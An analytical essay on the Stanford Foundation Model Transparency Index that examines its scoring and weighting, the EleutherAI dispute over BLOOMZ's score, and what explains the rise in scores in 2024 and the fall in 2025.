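Agreement between colleagues also cannot reveal a bias they share. Both scorers belonged to the team that ran the index, and some of its members had past or present ties to the companies. Rishi Bommasani, who led the project, is one of the more than 350 people who wrote the paper on BLOOM, the model from which BigScience made BLOOMZ, and the team often cited that paper when it scored BLOOMZ. The team disclosed these ties and published a justification for every score, which anyone can check. Critics soon argued over whether the questions themselves were fair to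 BLOOMZ, which an agreement rate cannot show.

### One point each is also a weighting

Each indicator in the 2023 index was worth one point, so topics with more indicators counted for more in the score, although the team did not assign weights to topics. Data labour and compute were worth seven points each, and the size of the model was worth one.

A single disclosure can also earn several points. A developer that lets anyone download its training data gets one point for direct access and another for letting outsiders query the data, because the team counts direct access as a way to query it. But two points is not much for releasing an entire dataset, which a reader could use to answer many questions the developer never thought to address. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the index may give too little credit for releasing model weights, data and code.

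The mix of questions affects who comes first. Without the upstream indicators, OpenAI would have led in 2023 with 41 points, one more than Meta. On the upstream indicators alone, Hugging Face came first and Meta third, while OpenAI scored one-third as many points as Hugging Face. The upstream score is a better guide to openness about training than the total, since OpenAI came third overall despite disclosing very little about training.

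The same problem appears in the 2025 results, where the scores are closer. Google has 41 points in total and Amazon has 39. But if we calculate the percentage of points each company earned on each topic and average those percentages, Amazon gets 42% and Google 40%, even though neither company's disclosures have changed.

The two methods give different answers because some topics have more indicators than others. In the 2025 edition, data acquisition has 12 indicators and data processing has three. A point in either topic adds the same amount to the plain total. In the average by topic, a point for data processing raises the company's score four times as much as a point for data acquisition, because it is worth a third of its topic's score rather than a twelfth. Amazon did relatively well on topics with few indicators, and Google did relatively well on topics with many.

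Averaging by topic is not obviously fairer, because the result would depend on where the researchers draw the lines between topics. Splitting one topic into two would double its weight. The researchers would do better to decide how much each subject matters and defend that choice openly. Bommasani and colleagues call weighting one of their core decisions and promise to discuss its shortcomings, but do not discuss it in their limitations section. As things stand, a two-point gap such as the one between Google and Amazon can't show which company is more transparent.

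### What yes-or-no scoring leaves out

Bommasani and colleagues scored each question as one or zero because it is easier to decide whether an answer meets one fixed standard than whether it deserves two points or three, and because narrow questions overlap less. They acknowledge that this loses information. A developer that just misses the standard gets the same zero as one that discloses nothing, and every developer that passes gets one point however much it discloses.

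Meta narrowly missed the point for compute usage. It earned the points for disclosing Llama 2's size and the amount of training data, and anyone can estimate the compute by multiplying those two figures together and then by six. But Meta had not given the total itself, so it scored zero, the same score as Inflection, which had disclosed neither figure.

Stability AI's result is odder because it got no point for data sources, even though anyone could download the data behind Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator, and the company earned both points for data access. Amazon, which had released no data, also got no point for data sources. This is probably because the scorers required developers to state a fact in their documentation or point readers to it, and making data available to download doesn't by itself tell readers where the data came from.

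Some scores of 1 are just as uninformative. All three open developers earned a point for disclosing how many applications depended on their models, because Hugging Face's website lists the public demonstrations that use each model. "The Foundation Model Transparency Index" calls this a poor proxy for the actual number of applications, since most uses of a downloadable model never appear there.

When an answer seemed to deserve half a point, the researchers usually gave it a full point, and they read unclear documents in the company's favour. The average score of 37 therefore reflects lenient marking. Some answers that scored one may have been barely good enough, and some that scored zero may still have been partly useful.

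A fixed standard also gives companies no reason to go beyond it. In the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI published each dataset's share of the training mix. None of the 2023 indicators covered those shares, so a developer could have earned the same points by naming its sources and giving one rounded total.

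## The dispute over BLOOMZ: whether the index rewards transparency or paperwork

BLOOMZ scored 53 in the 2023 index and GPT-4 scored 48. Anyone could download BLOOMZ's weights and training data, whereas OpenAI had withheld most facts about how it built GPT-4. Many people who worked on open models thought a five-point gap was far too small.

*How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, 2023) made the most detailed objection the same month. Nathan Lambert wrote it with SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron. All four had worked on BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions that took part in the project. One of those institutions, the open research group EleutherAI, published the critique on its blog and later revised it. The critics scored BLOOMZ themselves at 87%, which they lowered to 85% in the revision.

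### Where GPT-4 caught up

The published scores for each indicator show why the totals were so close.

| Indicators | Questions | BLOOMZ | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream: data, labour, compute, methods | 32 | 21 | 7 |
| Basic facts about the model, access to it, cost of running it | 11 | 10 | 5 |
| Capabilities, limitations, trustworthiness | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Risks and mitigations | 12 | 0 | 7 |
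| Policies on use and on the model's behaviour | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| Other downstream indicators | 27 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 53 | 48 |

GPT-4's total score was close to BLOOMZ's mainly because of 20 questions about risks, mitigations (steps a developer takes to reduce those risks) and policies, on which GPT-4 earned 13 points and BLOOMZ earned one. On the other 80 questions, BLOOMZ earned 52 points and GPT-4 earned 35. The critics argue that many of those 20 questions have little to do with transparency, and that the index team overlooked facts BLOOMZ's developers had published.

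### Disputed facts

One indicator covers who owned the main hardware used to build the model. A developer can earn the point by naming a cloud provider or a national supercomputer. Bommasani and colleagues gave the point to GPT-4 but not to BLOOMZ. According to EleutherAI, the BLOOMZ paper names the owner, and the model's documentation links to that paper at the start. If so, BLOOMZ should have received the point, since a link to the source was enough under the team's rules.

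The critics go further and suggest that the team disregarded open-access papers in general. That is unlikely, since the team often cited the BLOOM paper when it scored BLOOMZ. A simpler explanation is that the team missed a document, which was a common reason the two scorers disagreed.

A second disputed indicator is whether the developer describes who can and cannot use the model. GPT-4 again got the point and BLOOMZ did not. The critics reply that BLOOMZ's RAIL licence covers this, and conclude that the team treated a company's terms of service as transparent but not an open licence. But the team did give BLOOMZ points for having a licence and for stating which uses it permits and prohibits. A list of forbidden uses does not necessarily say who may use a model, so the zero is defensible on a strict reading. Still, that reading serves little purpose when anyone can download the model, because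 stating who can use it would raise the score without telling readers anything new.

The critics also disagreed with the choice of model. They would have scored BLOOM, which BigScience built specifically to demonstrate transparent development and documented unusually well, instead of BLOOMZ, a further-trained version of it. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that Hugging Face had described the creators, licences and personal information in BLOOM's training data. It had not done so for the data added to make BLOOMZ, so BLOOMZ got no points on those subjects. They call this problem "documentation transience", meaning that documents about one model may no longer be accurate for a model derived from it. The team therefore required documentation that covered the derived model, and Islam and Zaman later followed a similar rule in their audit. The rule is sound, but Hugging Face probably lost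 several points because the team chose BLOOMZ.

The critics made factual mistakes too. In the first version, Lambert and his co-authors complained that BLOOMZ had lost points for not disclosing its data workers' pay and location, but it had earned both points. The location standard only required developers to name countries, and a developer could earn the pay point by stating that it paid nobody. EleutherAI removed the complaint from the revised version but left in a later sentence that refers to it. The first version also stated that the index gave no reward for releasing weights, and the revision corrects this error.

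These disputes matter because objections to the questions alone cannot raise BLOOMZ's score to 85%. BLOOMZ missed 13 points on usage policy, model behaviour policy and impact, the three topics the critics consider most unfair. Adding all 13 would raise its score from 53 to 66 out of 100. Removing those questions instead would give it 53 out of 87, or 61%. Either way, BLOOMZ would need about 20 more points to reach 85%, and the critics' post gives specific evidence for only a few of them.

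Both scores come from interested parties. The critics were close to BLOOMZ, but so were index researchers Bommasani and Shayne Longpre, who had contributed to BLOOM. The project's code repository describes the team's scores as "the only validated scores", meaning the team checked them by its own procedure.

### Disputed weights

In the revised critique, EleutherAI counts one point in the index for releasing a model's weights and two for releasing its training data. For researchers, these releases are the core of transparency because they let outsiders study the model and test what the developer has written about it. Lambert adds that most claims about a closed model are impossible to verify. The index gives a point for a statement that meets its standard, whether or not anyone can check it.

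The index's researchers replied, in correspondence that EleutherAI quotes, that a developer who releases weights earns points on six indicators. These cover full access to the model, the procedure for getting access, the ability to query the model, version numbers, a change log and a policy on retiring old versions. All three open developers earned all six. But GPT-4 earned five of them without releasing weights, so the reply does not answer the objection.

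The effect of a different weighting is easy to calculate. BLOOMZ earned all three points for releasing weights and data, and 50 of the other 97. GPT-4 earned none of the three and 48 of the 97. If w is the share of the total score given to the three release indicators, BLOOMZ's lead in points is

lead = 100w + (1 − w) × 100 × (50 − 48)/97.

The three indicators make up 3% of the index score (w = 0.03), and BLOOMZ leads GPT-4 by five points. If they made up a fifth of the score, the lead would be about 22 points, with BLOOMZ at 61 and GPT-4 at 40. Stability AI would rise to 56 and pass Meta, which had released model weights but no data, at 50. A fifth is an arbitrary choice, and the critics do not propose a weight of their own. Their objection therefore shows that three points is low, but not what the ranking should be.

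*A new Stanford index to assess the transparency of leading AI models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, made the same complaint about equal weights and suggested that a company would lose only one point for withholding access to training data. It would actually lose two, which hardly weakens the argument.

The critics also object that GPT-4 got half the points for "methods" and "model basics", and they have the figure right. OpenAI earned two of the four methods points, one for naming the stages of training and one for saying what each was for. Giving a purpose such as making the model less harmful was enough to earn the second point. OpenAI also earned three of the six points for model basics, one for stating the kinds of input GPT-4 takes, one for stating the kind of output it gives, and one for having a central document such as a technical report. None of this would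 help anyone reproduce GPT-4. The critics say an index made for researchers would give GPT-4 a score of 0.

A zero would be too low, since OpenAI had admitted, for example, that some benchmark questions were in the training data. BLOOMZ also earned all ten points in these two topics, so the index did reflect the difference, but too little of it. On compute, BLOOMZ and GPT-4 each scored one point out of seven, BLOOMZ for disclosing the type and number of chips and GPT-4 for disclosing who owned them.

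GPT-4 gained its largest advantage outside the policies from the 12 questions on risks and mitigations. EleutherAI argues that writing about the harm a model might do is separate from being transparent, and compares it to a gun company handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries. This criticism is only partly fair. Two of GPT-4's seven points were for describing risks and mitigations and two were for giving examples, but the other three concerned tests, including tests by outsiders. A company that publishes test results discloses something the public could not otherwise know. One of those three points is strange, though, because OpenAI got credit for outsiders being able to reproduce its evaluation of deliberate misuse but no credit for having evaluated deliberate misuse rigorously.

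### Disputed purpose

Even if every factual error were corrected, the two sides would still disagree about what to measure. The critics distinguish a model, which a research group makes once and releases under a licence, from a hosted service, which a company runs and updates under terms of service. They argue that the index really measures how well a company has documented a commercial product. They say that this would be useful to customers, but that the team should have described the index that way.

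Some of the index's questions support the critics. Two of them cover whether the developer gives users a reason when it takes action against them and whether users can appeal, but a group that puts files online for anyone to download has no accounts to suspend. For Meta's Llama 2, the team used the terms of service of Microsoft's cloud service, the model's main distribution channel, so Meta got a point for a document that another company had written.

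EleutherAI counts more than ten questions that cannot apply to a research release, including how many people the model affects and in which industries they use it. Hugging Face could only find this out by monitoring people who had downloaded BLOOMZ, which would breach their trust and might not be technically possible. But removing these questions changes the scores less than the complaint suggests. Without the 15 questions on usage policy, model behaviour policy and impact, BLOOMZ rises from 53% to 60% and GPT-4 stays at 48%. The impact questions do not affect the gap between the two models, because each earned one point on them.

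The critics also say that more than ten questions assume developers store and sell users' data, and that BLOOMZ lost seven points as a result. This count is hard to reconcile with the index, which has only three indicators under user data protection. BLOOMZ received points for two of them, as did every other model. The critics must have reached ten by including questions on monitoring and usage statistics, which a developer could answer without selling anything.

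When critics objected that some questions were inapplicable, the index's researchers replied in correspondence that a developer would earn the points by disclosing that it does not store or sell user data. Bommasani and colleagues likewise write that open developers can be fully transparent by explaining how much they monitor the use of their models. The critics consider it unreasonable to expect researchers to foresee and deny everything that someone might later criticise. Saying that nobody monitors the model gives readers some information, but a developer who answers a dozen such questions with "we do not do this" gains a dozen points, four times as many as for releasing the weights and all the data.

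Bommasani and colleagues included so many questions about use because use is the most direct way AI affects society, and earlier work on transparency had mostly neglected it. But BLOOMZ was an awkward model to use for scoring a company. By EleutherAI's count, only four of the BLOOMZ paper's 19 authors worked at Hugging Face, while EleutherAI and Yale University had three each. A score for Hugging Face as a supplier and a score for BLOOMZ as research would reasonably use different questions, but the index combined them in one number.

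According to Lambert, Longpre privately acknowledged flaws in the method and said the team had preferred to do something about transparency despite them. That is a fair defence of publishing a first attempt, but a weaker one of putting ten developers in a single ranking.

### Box-ticking and Goodhart's law

The critics' last argument is that once companies had seen the questions, they would aim for points and the index would stop being a good measure of transparency, an effect known as Goodhart's law. EleutherAI calls the index "a mostly pay-to-win game", in which a company hires staff to write a document for each indicator and collects the points without revealing anything of value. Independent researchers, who can't afford the staff, would fall behind.

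The 2023 results do not show this happening. The DeepLearning.AI article notes that scores did not follow company size, since Meta and the much smaller BigScience took the top two places. Companies also could not have written their documents to suit the index, because the team counted only what was public before it released the questions. Any effect of the kind Goodhart's law predicts would therefore appear only in later editions.

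Bommasani and colleagues anticipated much of the criticism. They cite Goodhart's law in their paper and warn that companies could add minor details on easy indicators without becoming meaningfully more transparent. They recommend reading the index alongside other measures of a company's conduct, but this does little to change the incentive to add such details. The 2025 journal version includes a paragraph on "uneven costs" that was not in the 2023 paper. In it, they concede the critics' point about staff and advise against relying too heavily on the results to the detriment of particular companies. They also argue that disclosure always takes somebody's time, so some advantage for larger companies may be unavoidable.

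Wider research on transparency suggests that even honest and useful disclosures may leave bad practices in place. Bommasani and colleagues cite Ananny and Crawford's 2018 article on the limits of transparency, and say that organisations often keep bad practices unless the public or a government puts pressure on them. They take the term "transparency-washing" from Monika Zalnieriute, who argued in 2021 that large technology companies promote transparency to distract from questions about their power. For example, a company that would find it expensive to raise data workers' wages might campaign for a rule that it must publish them instead. EleutherAI fears that the index gives such companies a ready-made list of things to publish. Bommasani and colleagues accept the risk but think disclosure rules may still suit a young industry, partly because stricter rules could disproportionately harm small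 and open developers.

The index's team later acknowledged giving some points for disclosures that were not useful, and made the indicators stricter for the 2025 edition. This supports the critics' complaint about easy points, but not their score of 85% for BLOOMZ.

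## The 2024 index: what changed when companies wrote their own reports

The index's team published its second edition in May 2024, about six months after the first. The average score rose from 37 to 58 and the top score from 54 to 85, on the same 100 indicators. But the team had changed how it gathered evidence, which makes the rise hard to interpret.

In 2023 the researchers searched for the evidence themselves. In 2024 they asked 19 companies to report on their own flagship models, and 14 agreed. As *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) explains, these reports could include facts that the companies had never published. Each company approved its report for release, and Stanford CRFM put all 14 online.

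The new method dealt with one of the complaints about BLOOMZ, because a company that writes its own report can point to documents the researchers might miss. It can also read the standard for each point and write an answer that meets it. Meta, for example, had narrowly missed the point for compute in 2023. A company in its position could now earn the point by reporting 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is six times the 70 billion parameters of the largest Llama 2 model multiplied by its 2 trillion training tokens.

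### What the companies revealed

All 14 companies disclosed new information, on an average of 16.6 indicators each. At least four gave new information about compute, energy use and synthetic data, according to Stanford CRFM (2024). Companies also described their hardware and stated whether they had used human labour to produce data. No company had earned the point for compute in 2023, so the FLOP totals added to the public record. Of the 100 indicators, 96 were now met by at least one company, up from 82.

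Companies still disclosed little about the contents and ownership of their training data. Few reported its copyright status, its licences or the personal information it contained, and few gave outsiders access to it. Information about data workers' wages also remained scarce. Stanford CRFM found no real progress in disclosure of how well companies' safeguards worked or how many people used their models in particular regions. Legal risk may explain some of these gaps, since disclosing copyrighted training data could help someone suing the company, while disclosing a FLOP total would not.

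The results for data labour looked better than they were. The 14 companies earned 50% of the points on this topic, compared with 17% for the ten companies in 2023. But some of them stated that they used no data workers, and that one statement can also earn the points for pay, location and labour protections. Without those companies, the average falls to 36%, as *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* acknowledges. If k companies received full marks this way, then

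(100k + 36 × (14 − k)) / 14 = 50,

which gives a k of about three. A statement that a company employs no data workers is useful if it is true. It tells readers nothing about conditions at the companies that do employ them, though the topic's average rises all the same.

### Where the 21 points came from

The average could have risen because companies published more, because existing facts became easier to find, or because the set of companies changed. The last effect is the easiest to measure because eight companies appear in both editions.

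| Company | Model in 2023 | Model in 2024 | 2023 score | 2024 score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | Jurassic-2 | 25 | 75 | 50 |
| Hugging Face | BLOOMZ | StarCoder | 53 | 85 | 32 |
| Amazon | Titan Text | Titan Text Express | 12 | 41 | 29 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | Claude 3 | 36 | 51 | 15 |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Video Diffusion | 47 | 58 | 11 |
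| Google | PaLM 2 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 40 | 47 | 7 |
| Meta | Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 54 | 60 | 6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 48 | 49 | 1 |
| Average | | | 39.4 | 58.3 | 18.9 |

Cohere and Inflection, which had scored 34 and 21 in 2023, do not appear in the second edition. Leaving them out raises the 2023 average by 2.4 points without any company disclosing anything. The other eight then gained 18.9 points on average. Six newcomers (Adept, Aleph Alpha, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and Writer) averaged 57.5, which lowered the overall average by 0.3. Apart from rounding, these three figures account for the whole rise:

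2.4 + 18.9 − 0.3 ≈ 21.

The change in the set of companies therefore explains only about two points. Including the five companies that declined to take part could have made a bigger difference. If they had averaged 27.5, as Cohere and Inflection did in 2023, the average for all 19 would have been about 50.

The gains were also uneven. AI21 Labs, Hugging Face and Amazon accounted for almost three-quarters of the eight companies' total gain, while the other five gained an average of eight points. Some of the comparisons are between different models. Hugging Face's 2024 score is for StarCoder, a code-writing model from BigCode, a collaboration between Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow. But AI21 Labs had the largest gain, and a new model cannot explain it because both of the company's scores are for Jurassic-2.

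StarCoder's score of 85 also bears on the dispute over BLOOMZ. EleutherAI had said that more than ten of the questions could not apply to a research release. StarCoder, another openly released model from a research collaboration, missed only 15 points. A developer of such a model can evidently answer most of the questions, though some of the answers may be of little use.

New facts are harder to separate from facts that were merely easier to find. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* attributes 14.2 points of the average score to new disclosures. This is lower than 16.6, presumably because some of the new information fell short of the standard. Without those 14.2 points, the companies would have averaged about 44, still seven points more than in 2023. Some of those seven points came from the change in which companies were scored. The rest probably came from documents that the 2023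 search missed or that companies published later, including documents about newer models. Repeating the 2023 web search for the same 14 companies would have shown how much came from each source.

New disclosure therefore explains roughly two-thirds of the rise, although some companies had withdrawn information of this kind by the 2025 edition. In that edition, reports prepared by companies also scored higher than those prepared by the researchers.

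### Whether scoring companies makes them disclose more

The index's researchers believe their work contributed to the improvement. Wan and colleagues later wrote that the 2024 edition affected companies more directly than the first, because companies set up internal processes for it and published new information in their reports. This is hard to dispute in a narrow sense, since the team had asked for those reports.

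It is less clear that the 2023 ranking made companies more willing to answer. The six newcomers had no earlier score to improve on, yet their average was within a point of the average for the eight companies that had one. This suggests that being asked for a report mattered more than having received a low score. The comparison is imperfect, because the newcomers chose to take part and could read the 2023 questions and results first. Companies also faced other pressure at the time, as the European Union was completing its AI Act and voluntary codes from the White House and the G7 called for public reporting.

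On its website, AI21 Labs compared its score of 75 with OpenAI's 49, Anthropic's 51 and Meta's 60, and told customers that the result "underscores the reliability" of its models. A high score does not show that a model is reliable, since a company could earn many points by describing an unreliable model thoroughly. But being able to advertise a good score gives a company a commercial reason to seek one. *The politics of internet freedom rankings* (Lokot and Wijermars, 2023) describes a similar effect in research on country rankings, which put the most pressure on a government when they compare it with a peer or rival. It also notes that governments try to game such rankings.

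Ranking Digital Rights, one of the models for the index, has scored technology companies for much longer. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* cites Kogen's 2022 study of the organisation as evidence that an index can influence companies. In 2018 Rebecca MacKinnon, who directed Ranking Digital Rights, told DW Akademie that 17 of the 22 companies it evaluated had made changes over the previous year, many in direct response to the evaluation. The method had stayed the same, so a change in method could not explain these results, but MacKinnon was not a neutral judge of her own organisation's influence.

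Companies' scores in Ranking Digital Rights' index have also risen modestly. *The 2022 BTS Executive Summary* (2022) reports that every digital platform except Google improved at least slightly, and that the Chinese companies Baidu and Tencent each gained nearly three points. The two indexes use different questions, so their points are not equivalent. Still, the 2024 index's average gain of 19 points in six months looks more like the result of asking companies to fill in the answers than the usual response to a ranking.

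Stronger evidence comes from Gender Shades, an audit of commercial software that guesses gender from photographs. The auditors tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ in 2017 and publicly named the companies in February 2018. All three released new versions within about seven months of first receiving the results. When researchers repeated the test in August 2018, error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

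This suggests that naming companies worked, but the researchers had no 2017 results for Amazon and Kairos, so they could not tell whether those companies had improved too. Gender Shades also had an advantage over a transparency index, because outsiders could test the products. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, counting only the cases in which its software was at least 99% confident. The follow-up audit found 16.97%. The index's researchers could not run a similar test on a FLOP total or a statement about data workers that a company first disclosed in its report.

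### What a causal test would need

To find out whether scoring causes disclosure, researchers need to know what similar organisations do without a published score. Anderson, Buntaine and colleagues (2019) made this comparison in *Non-Governmental Monitoring of Local Governments Increases Compliance with Central Mandates*. They scored 50 Chinese city governments from 0 to 100 on how well they followed national rules for publishing pollution information. They then chose 25 at random and, with a Chinese environmental group, published those cities' scores. They kept scoring the other 25 without telling them.

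| Average score | Before | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with published scores | 39.9 | 48.8 | 53.4 |
| Cities with secret scores | 39.8 | 41.5 | 46.3 |

The effect of publishing the scores is the difference between the two groups' gains:

effect = (gain with published scores) − (gain with secret scores).

After two years the difference is 13.5 − 6.5, or about seven points. Looking only at the cities with published scores would have nearly doubled the estimated effect of the ratings, because the national government was tightening its rules for every city. The second-year result is less certain than the first, with a p-value of 0.06, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time.

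The seven-point effect may not carry over to AI companies. Anderson and colleagues chose cities they expected to respond well, and they attribute the effect mainly to the national government, which could use the scores to supervise local officials. They found little sign that the public paid more attention to pollution. No comparable superior checked whether the 14 AI companies answered the index's questions. As VoxDev's *Air pollution in China* explains, the ratings covered only whether cities published the required information, so a better score did not mean cleaner air.

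A similar experiment on AI companies would have to give up the main innovation of the 2024 edition. Asking a company for a report reveals that someone is scoring it, so the researchers would have to score both groups from public documents, as they did in 2023. They would also need far more companies. The gains of the eight companies in both editions have a standard deviation of about 17 points. With n companies in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups (the typical size of a gap due to chance) would be about

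17 × √(2/n).

With two groups of seven companies, the standard error is about nine points, which is larger than the effect in the Chinese experiment. For a seven-point effect to be twice the standard error, each group would need about 47 companies. Gains might vary less if the method stayed the same, but there are still too few major developers for such a test.

The researchers could randomise indicators instead. They could write a new set, score every company on all of them in secret, and publish a random half with the results. A year later they would score all of them again. If companies had disclosed more only on the published half, the index would have caused the change, but it would also have shown companies which disclosures would earn points, as EleutherAI had warned. A rise on both halves would be harder to interpret, because either the index or something else could have made companies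 more open in general.

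## The 2025 index: how much of the fall in scores was real

The third edition of the index came out in December 2025. The thirteen companies it scored averaged 40.69 points out of 100, compared with an average of 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, tied for last with 14.

Stanford University (2025) described a "general decline in transparency". Some companies did stop publishing kinds of information they had published a year earlier. But nearly two-thirds of the 17-point fall in scores came from scoring a different set of companies. The Stanford team also rewrote most of the questions and prepared six of the 13 reports itself.

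| Company | Flagship model in 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report | 2024 score | 2025 score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Company | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Company | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Company | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Researchers | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Company | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Company | 41 | 39 | −2 |
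| OpenAI | o3 | Company | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Researchers | – | 32 | – |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Company | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Researchers | – | 26 | – |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Researchers | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Researchers | – | 14 | – |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Researchers | – | 14 | – |

The average of the 2025 scores in the table matches the published average. Wan and colleagues give lower scores for a few companies in parts of their text, such as 28 for Meta. These look like scores from an earlier round that were not updated.

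### A different set of companies

Nine companies appear in both editions. Their average score fell about six points, from 55.3 in 2024 to 49.2 in 2025. The rest of the overall fall came from companies leaving or joining the index.

Hugging Face, Stability AI, Microsoft, Adept and Aleph Alpha left. They had averaged 62.6 in 2024, so losing them lowered the average by 2.6 points. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined with an average of 21.5, which took off another 8.5 points. Together with the fall among the other nine, this gives

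2.6 + 6.1 + 8.5 = 17.2,

which is the whole drop from 57.9 (the 2024 average before rounding) to 40.7.

The 2024 average was probably too high, because it covered only companies that had agreed to write a report. In 2025 the team also scored six companies that it considered too important to omit, even though they had not submitted reports. The four companies new to the index were all in this group. Their low scores pulled the average down, but including them made it more representative of the industry.

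Companies did become less willing to take part. According to Bommasani and colleagues, 74% of the companies approached in 2024 wrote a report, compared with 30% (seven of 23) in 2025, and all seven had taken part before. One company that declined said it did not consider itself an AI developer. Another said this kind of transparency was unsuitable for a business that sells to other businesses, and a third said it was too busy. The drop in participation is evidence of declining openness that does not depend on how the answers were scored, although refusing to fill in a questionnaire is different from withholding facts. Anthropic did not write a report in 2025, but its staff worked extensively with the researchers on the one they wrote about the company.

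### Reports that companies wrote and reports that researchers wrote

The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while the six whose reports the researchers wrote, with help from an AI agent, averaged 25.

This affects the comparison with 2024 because Anthropic and Mistral had written their own reports that year. Together they lost 42 points, out of a net loss of 55 for all nine companies. The average score of the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years fell only slightly, from 56.0 to 54.1.

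A company that writes its own report can publish a fact for the first time, while researchers have to rely on documents written for other purposes. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, for example, quotes terms of service that allow Mistral to train its models on customer data. The scorers gave no point because the clause did not show which products' data Mistral had used, a gap the company might have filled with one sentence.

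Companies whose reports were written by the researchers were at the greatest disadvantage on the upstream indicators, which cover training. On 59% of these indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point, compared with 17% of the indicators about the model and 22% of those about its use. Companies with researcher-written reports earned, on average, about a quarter as many upstream points as the others, but more than half as many in each of the other two domains.

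Companies also gained points after the first round of scoring, when the team sent each one a draft and let it correct or add to its answers. Scores then rose by an average of 9.7 points, and AI21's rose by 19. In 2023, companies could only point to information that was already public, and their objections added an average of one point. A score in the later editions therefore partly measures how much time a company spent on the index.

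The reporting method does not explain the whole gap. Wan and colleagues looked separately at six indicators that depend on something public by nature, such as downloadable weights or terms of use. The companies that had written their own reports scored 4.6 out of 6 on average and the others scored 3.5, so the second group was less open even where the researchers could have found everything.

The groups also differed in their customers. IBM, Writer, AI21 and Amazon, which all wrote their own reports, sell their models mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build products with it. Without these four, the companies that wrote their own reports averaged 36 and the researchers' group averaged 25, which reduces the gap from 29 points to 11. Anthropic's 46 was also higher than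 the scores of Google, OpenAI and Meta, which all wrote their own reports. So doubling the scores of the researchers' group to correct for the method would be wrong.

The average for the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years was steady, but it is a poor summary because their scores moved apart. IBM and Writer gained 47 points between them, while the other five lost a total of 60. Among the six companies in all three editions, the average rose from 35.8 in 2023 to 53.8 in 2024, then fell to 43.0 in 2025. Meta and OpenAI dropped from the top two places in this group to the bottom two.

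### New questions, some stricter and some easier

The first two editions had used the same 100 indicators. For 2025 the team kept nine of them, adapted others into 36 and wrote 55 new ones. Wan and colleagues give this example of a stricter standard for disclosing what a model can do:

- Before: "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities".
- After: "a list of capabilities that were *specifically optimized* for during post-training".

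Under the old standard, a company could get credit for something as broad as saying that its language model generates text. The new standard requires a fact about how the company trained the model, and seven of the 13 companies met it.

The team also tightened the rules for letting outsiders repeat a company's tests. A company now has to release the code and prompts under an open-source licence, and only AI21 and IBM did this for their capability tests. A company also has to report the length of its final training run in both calendar time and total hours of chip time, and explain how it measured or estimated total compute.

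Other changes made points easier to earn. In 2023 a developer had to break down all its training data into recognisable sources, while in 2025 it only had to name the five largest sources for each way of acquiring data. The new questions also came with example answers, and IBM followed their format in almost all its answers.

It is therefore unclear how much the new questions lowered scores, or whether they lowered every company's score. To find out, the team would have to apply the 2025 standards to the 2024 reports, which contain no answers to the 55 new questions. The nine unchanged indicators allow a more direct comparison, but Wan and colleagues give only examples from that comparison, not a total. IBM's score of 95 shows that the new standards could be met.

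### What companies stopped disclosing

The clearest evidence of a real decline comes from comparing a company's answers on the same subject, whatever score they received.

| Company | Disclosed in 2024 | Disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 1.2 trillion training tokens and 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP for Jurassic-2 | Neither figure for Jamba 1.6 |
| OpenAI | Microsoft Azure as the compute provider for GPT-4 | No provider for o3 |
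| Meta | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips for Llama 2 | Type of chip and total chip hours for Llama 4, but no number of chips |

In each case the company withheld a fact about a newer model but did not retract what it had published about the older one. A reader can still learn how much text AI21 used for Jurassic-2, which Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024) records as a new disclosure made for the index. However, nobody can compare the older and newer models.

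AI21's two missing figures are useful together. With the rule of thumb for compute, C ≈ 6 × N × D, they give a rough size for Jurassic-2:

N ≈ 6.00 × 10²³ / (6 × 1.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 83 billion parameters.

AI21 discloses that its largest Jamba 1.6 model has 398 billion parameters, of which 94 billion are active for each token. But it doesn't disclose the number of training tokens or the training FLOP, so readers can't use one to estimate the other.

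AI21 seems to have misread the question about the size of its training data, rather than refused to give a token count. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report* shows that the company answered with the number of parameters in the model. Still, AI21 could have corrected this after receiving the draft scores. It more clearly withheld the compute total, writing "Not Disclosed". It also stopped giving figures for energy and carbon emissions and instead pointed to its cloud providers' sustainability programmes.

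OpenAI's omission of its compute provider is hard to justify. Nine of the 13 companies named theirs, making this by far the most commonly disclosed fact about training. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records the answer as "Not disclosed" and gives no reason. Naming the provider would not reveal how OpenAI trained o3, but regulators and researchers would learn who else holds records of the hardware and energy used.

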